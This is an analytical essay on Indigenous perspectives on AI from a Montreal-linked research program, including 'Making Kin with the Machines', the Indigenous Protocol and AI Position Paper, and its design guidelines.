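# Indigenous perspectives on AI from Montreal research programs

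## Who did this work, and the terms it uses

Since 2018, a group of Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers with links to Concordia University in Montreal has argued that people should understand artificial intelligence through relationships and duties. AI ethicists usually treat a system as a tool and ask whether it helps or harms humans. Members of this group also ask what its makers owe to the land that supplies materials for its hardware, the communities whose knowledge goes into its data and, in some cases, the system itself.

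Most of the argument comes from two publications and a research program. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues proposed that people include AI systems in their circle of relatives. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), by the working group of the same name, contains fourteen contributions, ranging from design guidelines to poetry. Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia edited it after two workshops in Honolulu. Lewis also directs the research program, Abundant Intelligences, with the Māori linguist Hēmi Whaanga of Massey University in New Zealand. It runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029. Its local research groups, called pods, bring Indigenous knowledge holders and artists together with AI researchers.

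### From video games to AI

Lewis, a professor of computation arts, came to this subject through games. He and Skawennati direct Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace, a network of artists and academics who build Indigenous virtual environments. Skawennati is a Kanien'kehá:ka (Mohawk) artist from Kahnawà:ke, the Mohawk territory across the St. Lawrence River from Montreal. In 2008 they began teaching storytelling and video game design to Kahnawà:ke students, and these classes became the Skins workshops. In 2015 they launched the Initiative for Indigenous Futures, a larger research group at Concordia that ran until 2022.

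The Initiative produced two video game workshops in Honolulu, where Lewis worked with Noelani Arista, a Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) historian at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. The two had talked for some time about how Hawaiians use digital technology to express their culture. Arista then found an essay contest inviting replies to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and forwarded the call to Lewis. Two more artists joined them: Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, and Suzanne Kite, an Oglála Lakȟóta composer and performer then studying for a doctorate at Concordia. The *Journal of Design and Science* published their essay, one of ten winners, on 16 July 2018.

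This work also started outside Montreal. In 2017 Angie Abdilla, a Trawlwoolway woman who founded the Australian consultancy Old Ways, New, published a paper with Robert Fitch on an Indigenous robotics workshop. They examined how Aboriginal ways of recording and passing on knowledge might inform the algorithms robots use to recognise patterns. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group names that paper and the 2018 essay as starting points, and adds that one could tell many other origin stories.

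Arista brought Abdilla and Lewis together. When CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, put out an international call for workshops on AI and society, Arista suggested Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones as collaborators. Parker Jones is a Kanaka Maoli neuroscientist and machine learning researcher at Oxford who belongs to the first generation to attend Hawaiian-language immersion schools. Davidson (2020), reporting on the project for CIFAR, lists Lewis, Abdilla, Parker Jones and D. Fox Harrell of MIT as its leaders. The consultancy Old Ways, New says it co-founded and funded the working group in 2018, and the position paper acknowledges substantial funding from it. This report uses "Montreal" as shorthand for a collaboration with Australian and Hawaiian founders.

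Māori researchers took part from the first workshop. Whaanga did not organize the workshops, but he and the neurobiologist Melanie Cheung each wrote an essay for the position paper and advised its editors. He later became a leader of Abundant Intelligences, which the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group describes on its website as an outgrowth of the workshops. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2025) sets out the program's research agenda.

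### Two workshops in Honolulu

Both workshops centered on the question "From an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" The organizers also asked how Indigenous thought could contribute to the wider debate on AI, and what the future would look like if AI helped both humans and non-humans flourish.

Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones spent a year planning the first meeting, with help from Arista, Kite and Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque doctoral student at the University of Hawaiʻi. They looked for people whose work involved both Indigenous culture and advanced digital technology, and considered professional and community practice, gender, geography and career stage. The working group says 35 people accepted, but its list of participants has 34 names. Old Ways, New says there were forty, all Indigenous technologists. The lower figure is safer because it is closer to the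 published list. The description is too narrow, since the list also includes historians, artists, a teacher of Hawaiian chant, several non-Indigenous collaborators and two CIFAR staff members.

The organizers required an Indigenous majority. They wanted a first conversation that started from their own communities' concerns, because they had seen Indigenous voices disappear in "global" policy discussions. They also feared that outsiders would pick out convenient pieces of Indigenous knowledge and misuse them.

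Most of the money came from CIFAR's AI & Society program, part of the Canadian government's $125 million national AI strategy. Facebook and the Royal Bank of Canada's foundation also supported that program. Additional funds came from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, the Initiative for Indigenous Futures, and Old Ways, New. The University of Hawaiʻi provided rooms and other resources.

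The first workshop, on 1 and 2 March 2019, opened at a Hawaiian cultural centre with an ʻawa ceremony, in which the hosts welcomed the visitors and reminded them of their obligations to their communities. That afternoon Brown asked small groups to imagine a gathering of their own community 50 to 100 years in the future, centred on an object or entity through which people relate to AI. Brown asked what it would be made of and how people would engage with it. Māori participants, worried about how knowledge will reach their grandchildren, speculated about "holographic aunties" who would help pass it on.

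On the second day, in a visualization laboratory at the university, participants condensed their notes into five themes:

- control over the hardware and software that communities depend on
- ethical ways to build anything
- language, landscape and culture
- art as a way to express values
- AI as *skabe*, from the Anishinaabe word for a helper at ceremonies

Participants returned to the protection of cultural knowledge three times over the two days. They agreed to keep the audio recordings internal and to have everyone review the position paper before publication, so that knowledge meant only for the people in the room would not become public. The published texts contain what participants chose to release, so a topic's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody discussed it.

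A smaller group of thirteen returned for a writing residency in two private houses in Honolulu from 26 May to 2 June 2019. Some wrote background essays, others wrote speculative stories and made artworks, and a third team built a prototype language app. By the end they had rough drafts of most of the position paper, which is dated 30 January 2020.

The working group's first reason for holding these meetings in Hawaiʻi, some 8,000 kilometres from Montreal, was that Lewis, Arista and Parker Jones all have ties there. Lewis, who belongs to the Hawaiian diaspora, was adopted as an infant by a family elsewhere and has been reconnecting with Hawaiian culture since 2014. The islands also lie between North America, Australia and New Zealand, so participants could share the burden of travel. The organizers also thought that Hawaiian ideas about the bond between people and land were a good basis for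 thinking about technology, and that the colonial picture of Indigenous people as "primitive" was less influential there.

Their last reason is that Hawaiʻi has one of the world's largest concentrations of Indigenous programmers and engineers. Lewis repeated this claim three years after the position paper, in the University of Hawaiʻi's *improve ai through indigenous knowledge* (2023). The organizers give no head count, so the claim rests on their knowledge of the field.

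### What the terms mean

*Protocol* has three senses in this work, and the organizers chose the word because these senses overlap. In Indigenous contexts, they use it for a community's guidelines for starting, keeping and changing relationships with other people and with animals, rocks or wind. It also covers the proper way to conduct an activity, from a formal ceremony to a grandchild's dealings with a grandparent. Hawaiian participants gave the example of making a fishing net, where the maker asks permission, shows appreciation and gives something in return through prayer, chant and song.

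In computing, a protocol is an agreed standard that lets software work with hardware and data move across a network. Whoever writes the standard decides what counts as data and as a successful exchange. In the sciences, a protocol is the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Cheung had already combined the scientific and Indigenous senses in a 2007 paper, written with colleagues, on laboratory work guided by *tikanga*, the Māori body of knowledge and customary practice. The working group cites the paper as a model for handling human brain tissue.

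The working group hopes to make engineers aware of the cultural assumptions they write into technical standards, and then to shape those standards to benefit Indigenous communities. This is difficult because a network standard is useful when every machine follows it the same way, while an Indigenous protocol belongs to a particular people and often to a particular place. An engineer who wants to build Cree or Hawaiian protocol into software must decide how much of that local character to keep.

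*Relationality* is the view that beings and knowledge exist through relationships. Lewis and colleagues quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, who describes knowledge as the relationship a person has with everything in creation. They add that relationships depend on context, most importantly place. *Kinship* is a network of relatives with mutual duties. In many Indigenous traditions, these relatives include animals, plants, stones and places. *Reciprocity* is the duty to give as well as receive within such a relationship.

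Two philosophical terms recur throughout. An *epistemology* is an account of what counts as knowledge, including whether a ceremony can convey knowledge of a territory. An *ontology* is an account of what exists and what kind of thing it is, including whether a stone is an object or a being. Both words appear in the plural because different peoples answer such questions differently.

They mainly criticize *anthropocentrism*, the view that humans are at the centre of value and other beings matter mainly for their use to humans. Lewis told Davidson that most new guidelines on AI "centre around the human", which he considers out of step with most Indigenous methodologies. The authors often contrast their position with "Western" thought, by which they mean a family of rationalist, instrumental and individualist frameworks from European and North American intellectual traditions.

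A *rights-based framing* of AI ethics starts from entitlements, chiefly human rights, that AI systems must not violate. One example the working group cites is the 2018 Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The group does not reject the language of rights altogether. Davidson reports that Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow contributor to the position paper, hopes AI designers will come to respect Indigenous protocols and data sovereignty as basic human rights. *Indigenous data sovereignty* is the authority of an Indigenous people to govern how others collect, hold and use data about them, their lands and their knowledge. Running Wolf counts "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors" among such data.

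*Alignment*, a term from AI safety research, is the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions or values of chosen people. The position paper uses the verb in its everyday sense, defining ethical design as design that aligns with Indigenous perspectives on a good life. The shared word should not suggest a shared research program, because people did not come to Honolulu to work on the technical problem of getting a system to follow a given set of values.

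### Whom the authors speak for

"Making Kin with the Machines" (2018) and the "Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper" both state that none of their authors speaks for a particular community or for Indigenous peoples in general. In his part of the 2018 essay, Pechawis adds that he speaks only for himself, that his grasp of Cree understanding is imperfect, and that he relied heavily on the language keeper Keith Goulet.

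This caution follows from the working group's belief that ways of knowing grow out of particular territories. Peoples with different territories will then know different things, so a single "Indigenous perspective" cannot exist. The group says this explicitly, and argues that scholars who merged diverse practices into one have damaged Indigenous thought. Its core question refers to "an Indigenous perspective" in the singular, but must have many answers. The group uses "Indigenous" as "connective tissue rather than descriptive skin", to mark points of contact between peoples who remain different. It also warns outsiders that its guidelines cannot replace a relationship with a specific community.

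The workshops also cannot show how common any view is among Indigenous peoples, and their organizers do not claim otherwise. The organizers invited people who already took an interest in the future of AI, or who seemed likely to, and anyone who wanted nothing to do with the technology had little reason to come. Apart from the Basques, the communities on the working group's list are in North America, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific, and none is in Africa, Asia or South America. In *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an article in Kahnawake's newspaper The Eastern Door, Lewis acknowledged that not everybody agrees that Indigenous people should engage with AI at all. He answered that AI is coming regardless, and that ignoring it would leave Indigenous people worse off.

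## The proposal to treat AI as kin

Chronogram, a magazine in New York's Hudson Valley, reported in March 2026 that "Making Kin with the Machines" is widely regarded as the founding text of the field now called Indigenous AI. Lewis and colleagues wrote it for a contest whose rules, published by Ito (2018) in *February 2018 Archives*, limited finalists to 5,000 words and promised each winner $10,000. They wrote the introduction and conclusion together, and in the sections between, Arista, Pechawis and Kite each made a separate argument, drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought respectively.

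### The reply to Joi Ito

In *Resisting Reduction*, Ito (2017) asked people to model AI on natural ecosystems, in which many kinds of exchange regulate one another. He argued against the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve exponentially until it surpasses humans and transforms their condition. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the copy of the manifesto on his website, he called belief in the Singularity a new religion and compared companies bent on endless growth to cancers. Instead of "artificial intelligence", he proposed "extended intelligence", a system that joins humans and machines. Designers would see themselves as participants in it and judge it by its flourishing, "a measure of vigor and health rather than scale or power".

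Lewis and colleagues accept much of Ito's argument. They quote his remark that everything interconnects and add that Indigenous people have said so for millennia. They also share his distrust of believers in the Singularity, whose thinking reminds them of the people who colonized North America and the Pacific. But they think he still puts humans at the centre. Their clearest evidence is his praise for the IEEE, an engineers' association, for drafting AI guidelines "around human well-being".

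That evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because the quotation stops too early. Ito praised the IEEE for designing around human wellbeing "instead of around economic impact", so he was contrasting people with profit. In the same passage he admires the Shinto priests who have rebuilt the shrine at Ise every twenty years for 1,300 years, and he ends by hoping that people can flourish in harmony with nature. The paper's case is stronger on machines. Ito discusses how machines will change the systems people live in but never asks whether people could owe a machine anything.

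Instead of extended intelligence, Lewis and colleagues propose an extended "circle of relationships" that includes network daemons (programs that run unseen in the background), robot dogs, and present and future AI. People would treat them with respect and reciprocity. Lewis and colleagues draw their idea of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who thought it required self-discipline toward other forms of life and a search for agreements with them that suit both sides. Human flourishing remains a goal, but they believe that people flourish only when all their kin do. MIT Press still uses the phrase "circle of relationships" to describe *Against Reduction*, a collection of essays inspired by Ito's manifesto.

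### Arista: land, food and shared power

Arista starts with the story of Hāloa. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who made the stars, had a stillborn child of that name. The kalo, or taro plant, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. A second child received his elder brother's name, and the plant has fed the generations since. Taro is therefore an elder relative as well as a crop. Arista reports that Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals that include poi, which is made from pounded taro.

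In this story, Hawaiians eat the body of their elder brother, and their kinship with him governs how they behave while doing so. Under the proposal, calling AI a relative does not require objecting to putting it to work.

Arista draws on the concept of *pono*, which means what is correct, balanced and beneficial. She treats it as a measure of the quality of life, which she says people can judge only by the health of land and people together. She thinks it makes little sense to reduce *pono* to a single number or to one person's benefit. She has a precedent for applying *pono* to a new situation. In 1843, when Hawaiians celebrated the restoration of their rule, King Kamehameha III declared that righteousness perpetuates the life of the land.

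*Mana* is power, life force or prestige, and it passes between those in a relationship. Arista asks how much *mana* people should give AI. She writes that people now imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to the *mana* and wealth of its developers. She considers this relationship one-sided and expects it to upset the balance between people and AI and among people, and to disrupt the earth's capacity to sustain them.

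Arista's alternative is ʻĀIna, a pun that respells *ʻāina*, the Hawaiian word for land, so that the letters AI stand out. The new name suggests that people should treat AI as they treat everything that nourishes and supports them.

Arista offers this argument by analogy as a suggestion, and she does not say that AI thinks or has a spirit. The analogy is clearly incomplete because no genealogy links Hawaiians to software as Hāloa's story links them to taro. Many critics of AI would also deny that it nourishes anyone. Her new name works better as a standard for judging AI than as a description of it. A system that enriches a distant company and wears out the land would fail that standard.

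### Pechawis: Cree kin terms for an AI

Pechawis sets some of his contribution to the essay in a speculative future. He assumes "strong AI", by which he means machines that experience consciousness, and avatars through which these machines mix with people. His main concept is *wahkohtowin*, the state of being related to others within and beyond the immediate family.

The Plains Cree language sorts everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate, while a record, a radio and a television set are inanimate. A thing's category can change with how people use it, since certain toys are animate only while a child plays with them. Pechawis says that neither category is better and that everything in both has a place in the circle of kinship. Grammar therefore does not decide what counts as kin.

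In May 2018 Pechawis phoned Keith Goulet, the language keeper he relied on, and asked whether Cree people would accept AIs as kin. Goulet went straight to how to address them. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and an AI that was an older sister would be *nimis*. Other terms would cover uncles and aunts. These words place a relative by age and role, so using one implies something about how the speaker and the relative should behave toward each other.

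Pechawis then asked whether Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle. After some thought, Goulet said yes, "but with a proviso". He said that he, like most people, would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He added that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AIs, and Pechawis agrees this is likely.

Pechawis concludes that acceptance depends partly on how human, or perhaps how natural, an AI seems. These qualities differ, since a giraffe is natural without being human, and a machine that talks fluently may seem human but still strike people as unnatural. Goulet's example shows that a person can accept a being as kin and still rank it well below a grandchild, but it doesn't show which quality would count for more.

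Pechawis sees bringing AIs into Cree cultural life as the next step. He would like Indigenous developers to build their own systems, but Indigenous people make up only about 5 percent of the population in Canada and 2 percent in the United States, so other people will build nearly all AI. He therefore suggests that Indigenous people could host AIs made by others. He thinks an advanced AI could easily learn an Indigenous language, and that its hosts could then share Cree understanding with it and perhaps invite it to sacred ceremonies. He wants to influence AI in this way because he fears AI that serves governments and corporations more than he fears AI that turns on humanity.

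This plan raises questions about spirit that he leaves open. He asks whether an AI that becomes aware of itself automatically gains a spirit, or whether today's machines already have spirits, as many objects do. He also wonders whether AIs would have their own spirit world, and whether humans could understand it.

A later Indigenous-led AI project, wâsikan kisewâtisiwin, has taken a comparable step in practice. An Elders Circle of First Nations, Métis and Inuit people guides the project and recommended a ceremony to seek direction from the ancestors, according to the Edmonton magazine Edify (2025). A team member said the ancestors allowed them to continue teaching the model who they are, if they did so slowly, cautiously and with elders. The ceremony concerned how to teach the model and did not address whether the model is a relative.

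### Kite: spirits, stones and mines

Kite argues that people must first recognise non-humans as beings, and that this recognition is already part of Lakota ontologies. She sets aside the central question in most discussions of AI's moral standing, which is which machines are intelligent enough to deserve consideration. She describes slavery as the end result of any ontology in which non-humans are unworthy of relationship, and writes that if people can enslave even one object under such an ontology, nothing is safe from enslavement.

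Kite's model of a good relationship is the *huŋká*, a formal Lakota ceremony for making relatives. It makes two people relatives of each other and of everyone else who has gone through it. Kite quotes the ethnographer James R. Walker, who wrote that anyone considering the ceremony should first ask whether he can provide for the feasts, and that he should give away all his possessions and ask his friends and family to give as well. Kite notes that the *huŋká* makes only human relatives. She uses it because it shows how much people may have to give in a reciprocal relationship, and because there are right and wrong ways to perform it.

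Kite then asks who can enter such a relationship. One possible answer is any being with *interiority*, a term she takes from the anthropologist Philippe Descola. It covers mind, soul and consciousness, including feelings and the ability to dream. She reports that in the Lakota world animals, rocks, trees and weather have interiority, and so do medicine bundles, regalia and weapons. People make the last three, so on this account a thing made by people can have an inner life.

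In Lakota cosmology, a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives each being its breath and spirit, and the spirits come from the stars. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and bribe them, but cannot create them. Kite contrasts this with science fiction scenes in which a machine wakes up by itself or an engineer brings it to life. An engineer could at most build something that holds a spirit from elsewhere. Kite asks whether machines already contain such spirits, but does not answer. Her part of the essay takes its title from *wakȟáŋ*, which she understands as sacred or holy and explains as "that which cannot be understood".

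Kite is more definite about stones. Her grandfather Standing Cloud (Bill Stover) described the stones in his hand as ancestors who would speak through him to help all people. AI consists of code and materials from the earth, so she reasons that people who form a relationship with AI also form one with the stones and the mines. They must therefore reconsider the standing of every component, back to where it was mined.

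Kite has built much of her later work on this idea. The Vera List Center's *Kite catalogue* (2021), for an exhibition in New York, presents metals, rocks and minerals as capable of volition and kinship with humans. In The New School's *Artist Suzanne Kite Debuts New Show*, Kite recalled that she had many theories about Lakota people and stones "but there was no research yet", so she had to go and make it. Lakota teachings about stones are old, and she cites her grandfather and published ethnography for them, but extending them to computers is largely her own work.

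### Where the three accounts differ

Pechawis, Arista and Kite would each view an ordinary spam filter in a data centre differently. Pechawis would give it a place in the circle because all things have one, but the AIs he imagines learning Cree and attending ceremonies are self-aware. Arista would ask what the filter does to the people and land around it and who gains power from it, so her answer could differ between two copies of the same program. For Kite, anyone who uses the filter already has a relationship with the minerals in the hardware, whatever the software can do.

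The three would also react differently to news that a machine had become conscious. Pechawis's hopes for sharing Cree culture depend on something like this happening. Arista's question about the exchange of power would stay the same. Kite would deny that the engineers had created a spirit, and might ask whether it had been there all along. Lewis and colleagues say in their conclusion that nobody understands consciousness and that machines are very far from having it. Arista and Kite do not require machines to be conscious, so the proposal as a whole can still stand.

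The shared introduction is less careful, since it gives some weight to a machine's resemblance to a living mind. There the authors say that people must consider where machines fit among their kin because machines behave in increasingly "sentient-like" ways. Kite, however, writes that questions about which entities show enough intelligence become irrelevant once one turns to Lakota ontology. The authors do not reconcile these positions.

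In a 2022 interview on the podcast The Good Robot (*Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI*), Lewis said the essay was meant to show differences between the traditions as well as common ground. He repeated Kite's saying that all stones can speak but only some will speak to you. He added that other traditions recognise stones as part of the world but do not form relationships with them. A community's protocol determines who may speak to which beings, and how.

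### From "non-humans can be relatives" to "AI is a relative"

If taro, animals and stones can be relatives, being non-human does not rule AI out. But concluding that AI is a relative requires a further premise.

The simplest argument for treating AI as kin is that everything is a relative. Pechawis says this of Cree kinship, and Leroy Little Bear, whom the paper quotes, says that in the Indigenous world everything is animate and has spirit. This premise makes AI kin, but it applies equally to any other object, such as a parking meter, so it gives no reason to pay special attention to AI. It also does little to establish what anyone owes AI, a question that Goulet's proviso does more to answer. Lewis's remark about stones shows that not every Indigenous tradition holds the premise.

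Kite's part of the 2018 argument relies on what computers are made of. Her 2026 essay, *Handdreamers’ Role in the Reforming of the Pupil*, sums it up as "stones can have interiority, and computers are just melted stones". Someone could accept that stones have an inner life and still doubt that it survives smelting, or that the spirit of a chip is the spirit of the program running on it. Engineers can also copy an AI model, which is a file, to thousands of machines, so it is hard to say which stones would be its body.

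These doubts barely weaken her practical conclusion. If the stones are relatives, people have duties to them and to the places they came from, whether or not the finished AI is also a relative. Readers who do not believe that stones have spirits can reach part of the same conclusion by considering how mining affects people nearby. This is the strongest part of the essay, and it is more about hardware than intelligence.

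Kinship might also be something people make, as they do in the *huŋká*. A community could then decide to bring AI in as kin without first discovering whether it "really" is. But reciprocity would be difficult to establish. Deloria wrote of covenants on a mutually agreeable basis, and a developer can train a system to declare its agreement to almost anything, so the system's consent would be poor evidence that it had accepted an obligation.

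"Making Kin with the Machines" gives another reason to avoid treating machines as slaves, one that does not depend on kinship. Its authors write that their own peoples were once declared non-human by scientists and preachers, and that the habit of treating human-like beings as slaves debases every human relationship it affects, including the master's. This argument requires only that a machine resemble a person, so it applies well to a talking assistant and poorly to the system that Pechawis imagines overseeing the American electrical grid.

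Together, these arguments show that Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thinkers can count AI among their relatives, and that members of a community could reasonably decide to do so. Pechawis makes a stronger claim when he writes that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin", but Goulet's proviso and the refusals that both men expect are reasons not to put it so firmly. None of the three arguments is a case for giving machines legal rights.

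### The objection at dinner

Pechawis himself reports the sharpest disagreement, which arose at a dinner he and his wife gave in early 2018 for mostly Native friends from several nations. When he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin, most of the guests opposed it. That surprised him, and the vehemence of some surprised him more. One guest later explained by email that they were wary "simply because AI has been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology".

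One dinner cannot show what Indigenous people in general think, and Pechawis gives no count. His account is still credible because he is describing resistance to his own view among people he knows well. It also matches Goulet's expectation that many Cree people would refuse.

Pechawis calls his guests' concerns valid and their fears well grounded, but he still believes the machines are kin and says that "our job is to imagine those relationships based not on fear but on love". This does not answer the guest's objection about who makes AI and for what purpose, because a loving attitude toward the machine changes neither.

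Arista's part of the essay offers a better reply. If AI is a relative, then a company that uses it to accumulate wealth and power has wronged the relative along with everyone else, which makes the charge against the company more serious. But kinship could also help the company, because people find it harder to give up a relative than a product, and a firm that sells AI would gain if its customers felt a duty to keep the relationship going. The essay does not discuss this risk.

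In *Indigenous AI*, an episode of the Native American-hosted podcast All My Relations, the Kanaka Maoli researcher Keolu Fox discussed the energy that servers consume and what AI means for Indigenous data sovereignty. Anyone who regards land as a relative will see that energy use as part of their relationship with it.

Kite told Chronogram that people first fault Native communities for using new technology at all, then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else. Her complaint is fair against outsiders who use the same technology without questioning their own use. It does not apply to Pechawis's guests, who were mostly Native themselves and objected to calling AI a relative.

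### Scale, and what has followed since 2018

Lewis and colleagues end by admitting that they do not know whether anyone can scale such distinctive frameworks into general guidelines for ethical relationships with AI, but say "we must try". They also expect a long path from these concepts to hardware requirements and software specifications.

In 2015 Arista began a Facebook group, "365 Days of Aloha", to teach the public what "aloha" means beyond the tourist industry's "love, hello and goodbye". She planned to explain a different shade of meaning each day. Definitions proved insufficient, so she added images, recordings, chants and hula, and asked members to correct her mistakes. She compares this to training a virtual audience. If one word needs years of context and correction, a design guideline that lists "aloha" as a principle will convey very little of its meaning.

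By 2022 Lewis was emphasizing local conditions. He told The Good Robot that good technology responds to them, and that engineers who build for hundreds of millions of people have overwritten much that matters to particular communities. On this view, failing to produce one general guideline would matter little if many communities could work out their own. Companies that sell the same model everywhere would find it hard to accommodate these separate guidelines.

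Lewis has also described the relationship in more modest terms. *MUTEK_IMG 5* (Lewis and Kite, 2020), the notice of a keynote the two gave in Montreal in August 2019, presents non-human intelligences as "potential partners" in a living system of mutual respect. In the 2022 interview, Lewis recalled a knowledge keeper who likened machine learning to having a vision, because both reveal patterns that people cannot see in everyday life. The man welcomed machines because he was excited that they would see things he could not, and he did not need to settle whether they had spirits.

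Other writers have also taken up kinship with machines. Klumbytė's *Algorithmic Kinning* starts from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway's view of making kin as a political practice of building affinities that does not depend on descent. This view makes it easier to include machines, which have no ancestors, but it gives up the genealogies and territories that hold kin networks together in the 2018 essay. Jiang, a graduate of Harvard's school of design, stays closer to the essay. She draws on Indigenous island traditions, especially those of the Pacific, to argue that new ways of conceiving AI can include the minerals, plants and animals that directly or indirectly shape it. Like Pechawis, she expects many kinds of AI rather than one.

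The 2018 essay inspired Decolonial Futures' *Entangled relationality artificial intelligence*, a text written as a conversation with an AI. The AI narrates in the first person and portrays AI as a participant in the web of life. The text is an interesting experiment but weak evidence that an AI can take part in a relationship, because chatbots readily adopt the outlook of the person they are talking to.

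In her recent writing, Kite sets limits on how far outsiders can take the proposal. In 2018 she and her three co-authors hoped that humans "as a species" would learn to treat machines as kin. She now warns that, without frameworks of Indigenous sovereignty, Western theorists too easily absorb Indigenous ideas without the responsibilities that come with them. She writes that relationships with non-human beings rest on "millennia of covenants", and that no external system can represent or defend them on a community's behalf.

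In line with this change, she told Chronogram that people who build AI should ask Indigenous communities what kind of AI they want. She considers reciprocity the most important Indigenous ethical value, and by it she means giving the land, the deer and the trees more than one takes from them. She sees today's computers as stones that people extracted and assembled without any protocol of relationship. Making an ethical computer would require changing this at every level, she said, and "we're just at the beginning now".

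## The proposal to build AI under Indigenous protocol

In 2018 Lewis and his co-authors expected that turning ideas about kinship into software specifications would be a long process. Two years later, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group tried to do some of that work in a position paper. The paper warns developers who assume they are making a product or tool that "they are actually building a relationship to which they should attend". The rest of the paper suggests how they might do so.

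### A paper without a single voice

Only three of the paper's roughly 200 pages contain design guidelines. The group divided the rest into contexts, vignettes and prototypes. The contexts describe the workshops and include Whaanga's essay on AI as a possible new colonizer. In the vignettes, five contributors imagine technologies that draw on particular cultures. One vignette, Lewis's "Quartet", is a sequence of poems about a child who grows up with three AIs. The prototypes section covers the language app Hua Kiʻi and "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a short story about a possible successor to the app. The group's count of fourteen contributions seems to include the introduction. The paper is dated January 2020, but Davidson announced it for CIFAR on 9 July.

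The group had already ruled out a single Indigenous perspective. It also objected to the declarations on AI ethics that governments, companies and universities were then publishing. The group thought these declarations put supposedly universal values first and considered culture only afterwards, and that others had often used universal ethics to push Indigenous peoples' values aside. A unified Indigenous declaration would have drawn the same objection from any community whose values it didn't reflect.

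The group chose a "somewhat multivocal and unruly format" instead, partly to remind readers that the conversation had only begun. It included stories and artworks because many Indigenous communities regard art as a primary way of communicating knowledge. The format makes the paper harder for engineers to use. They can start with the guidelines, which the group calls the closest thing to a summary of participants' views, but must work out for themselves which story bears on which guideline.

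### The first six guidelines

The seven guidelines are for anyone who develops AI with Indigenous communities, though the group thinks they will be useful elsewhere too. The last concerns Indigenous data sovereignty. None includes a test or a threshold, so anyone who wanted to check compliance would have to devise one.

*Locality* asks developers to design in partnership with specific communities, so that a system helps care for that community and still connects to the wider world. A company that followed this guideline would find its partner before it chose a product. An outsider could check for a signed agreement and for decisions the community had changed, but would find it harder to tell whether the partnership was genuine. The guideline also does not specify who speaks for a community when its council and elders disagree. A firm that trains one general model for the whole world cannot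 partner with every community the model will reach, although it could work with one of them to adapt the model.

Under the guideline *Relationality and reciprocity*, a primary design goal is to encode how humans and non-humans depend on one another. Developers of a tool for managing a salmon run, for instance, might record what people owe the river as well as how many fish it supplies. An inspector could check the database for such links, but could not easily tell whether the system "understands" them, which the guideline also calls for.

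Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Out of the Black Box*, applied this idea to an algorithm. They explored using an Aboriginal kinship system as the selection framework in genetic computing, in which a program combines candidate solutions over many generations and a selection rule decides which ones continue. They called their findings encouraging, though this is their own assessment of early work. Their approach would make relationality easier to check, because someone who knows the kinship system could compare it with the rule in the code.

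The same guideline says that AI systems "are also part of the circle of relationships" and lets each community decide their status. The paper's introduction is more cautious, leaving open whether AI should have a place in the circle at all. People who reject AI as kin, as most of Pechawis's dinner guests did, would find the introduction easier to accept. The guideline also mentions reciprocity but doesn't explain what anyone must give back.

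The guideline *Responsibility, relevance and accountability* makes a system's developers accountable first to the Indigenous community it serves. A developer could give that community the power to demand changes or switch the system off. This is the easiest of the six guidelines to check, because a contract can spell out those powers and the community can see whether they work. But the guideline covers only systems developed "by, with, or for Indigenous communities". Ashley Cordes, a media scholar and citizen of the Coquille Nation in Oregon, warns in her essay for the paper about biased AI in hiring, insurance, lending and medical care. Banks and employers usually acquire such systems for their own purposes, so the guideline would not cover many of them.

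The fourth guideline, *governance from protocol*, would make Indigenous protocol the foundation for rules on the "use, role and rights of AI entities in society". Communities would adapt existing protocols or develop new ones. Before writing access controls, a developer would ask knowledge keepers about who may use the system, when and how.

Michelle Lee Brown gives an example of how software could follow Indigenous protocol. Basque people have lived with eels for more than a thousand years, and Brown wants to revive practices of care that colonialism and large-scale harvesting disrupted. She first imagined a biotech eel that would house an AI, but nobody can yet build one, so she designed a virtual reality experience instead. In it, the player enters dark water and may meet an Eel Elder, which is both an eel and an AI.

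The Eel Elder checks the moon phase, the season, and the player's location and direction of movement before it offers a teaching, which it speaks only in Basque. At the wrong time it refuses to teach. A player who sings part of its song can bring it close but will still get no lesson, and if a player tries to force the lesson, the eel shakes its head and leaves. If a player quits without the proper ending, the eel may not appear next time.

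Most of the eel's rules need only a calendar and a few conditions, so Brown's design depends more on the protocol than on advanced AI. A tester could check that the eel follows the rules, for example by starting sessions on the wrong dates, but only people who know the Basque tradition could judge whether the rules are right. Some communities also keep parts of their protocol private, so outsiders could not fully check a system built on it.

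*Recognizing the cultural nature of computing* is partly the claim that every technology expresses a way of understanding the world. Designers should know their own cultural frameworks, watch for the biases these bring and find ways to accommodate other frameworks. They could write down the assumptions behind a system's categories and its measure of success, then ask people from another culture to challenge those assumptions. Reviewers could check that record, but not whether the designers had become more aware.

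Cordes gives an example of such an assumption. Lenders typically judge people by their repayment history and use of credit. She suggests that an Indigenous community could have an AI consider family lineage or volunteer hours instead. Her alternative needs the same scrutiny, since judging by lineage could disadvantage people who lost family ties because of colonial policies.

This guideline also calls computation a "cultural material" and urges communities to develop their own methods. In his essay on the workshops, Lewis imagines a programming language written in Crow, an operating system by Cheyenne computer scientists and networks that follow Coquille practices for weaving cattail trays.

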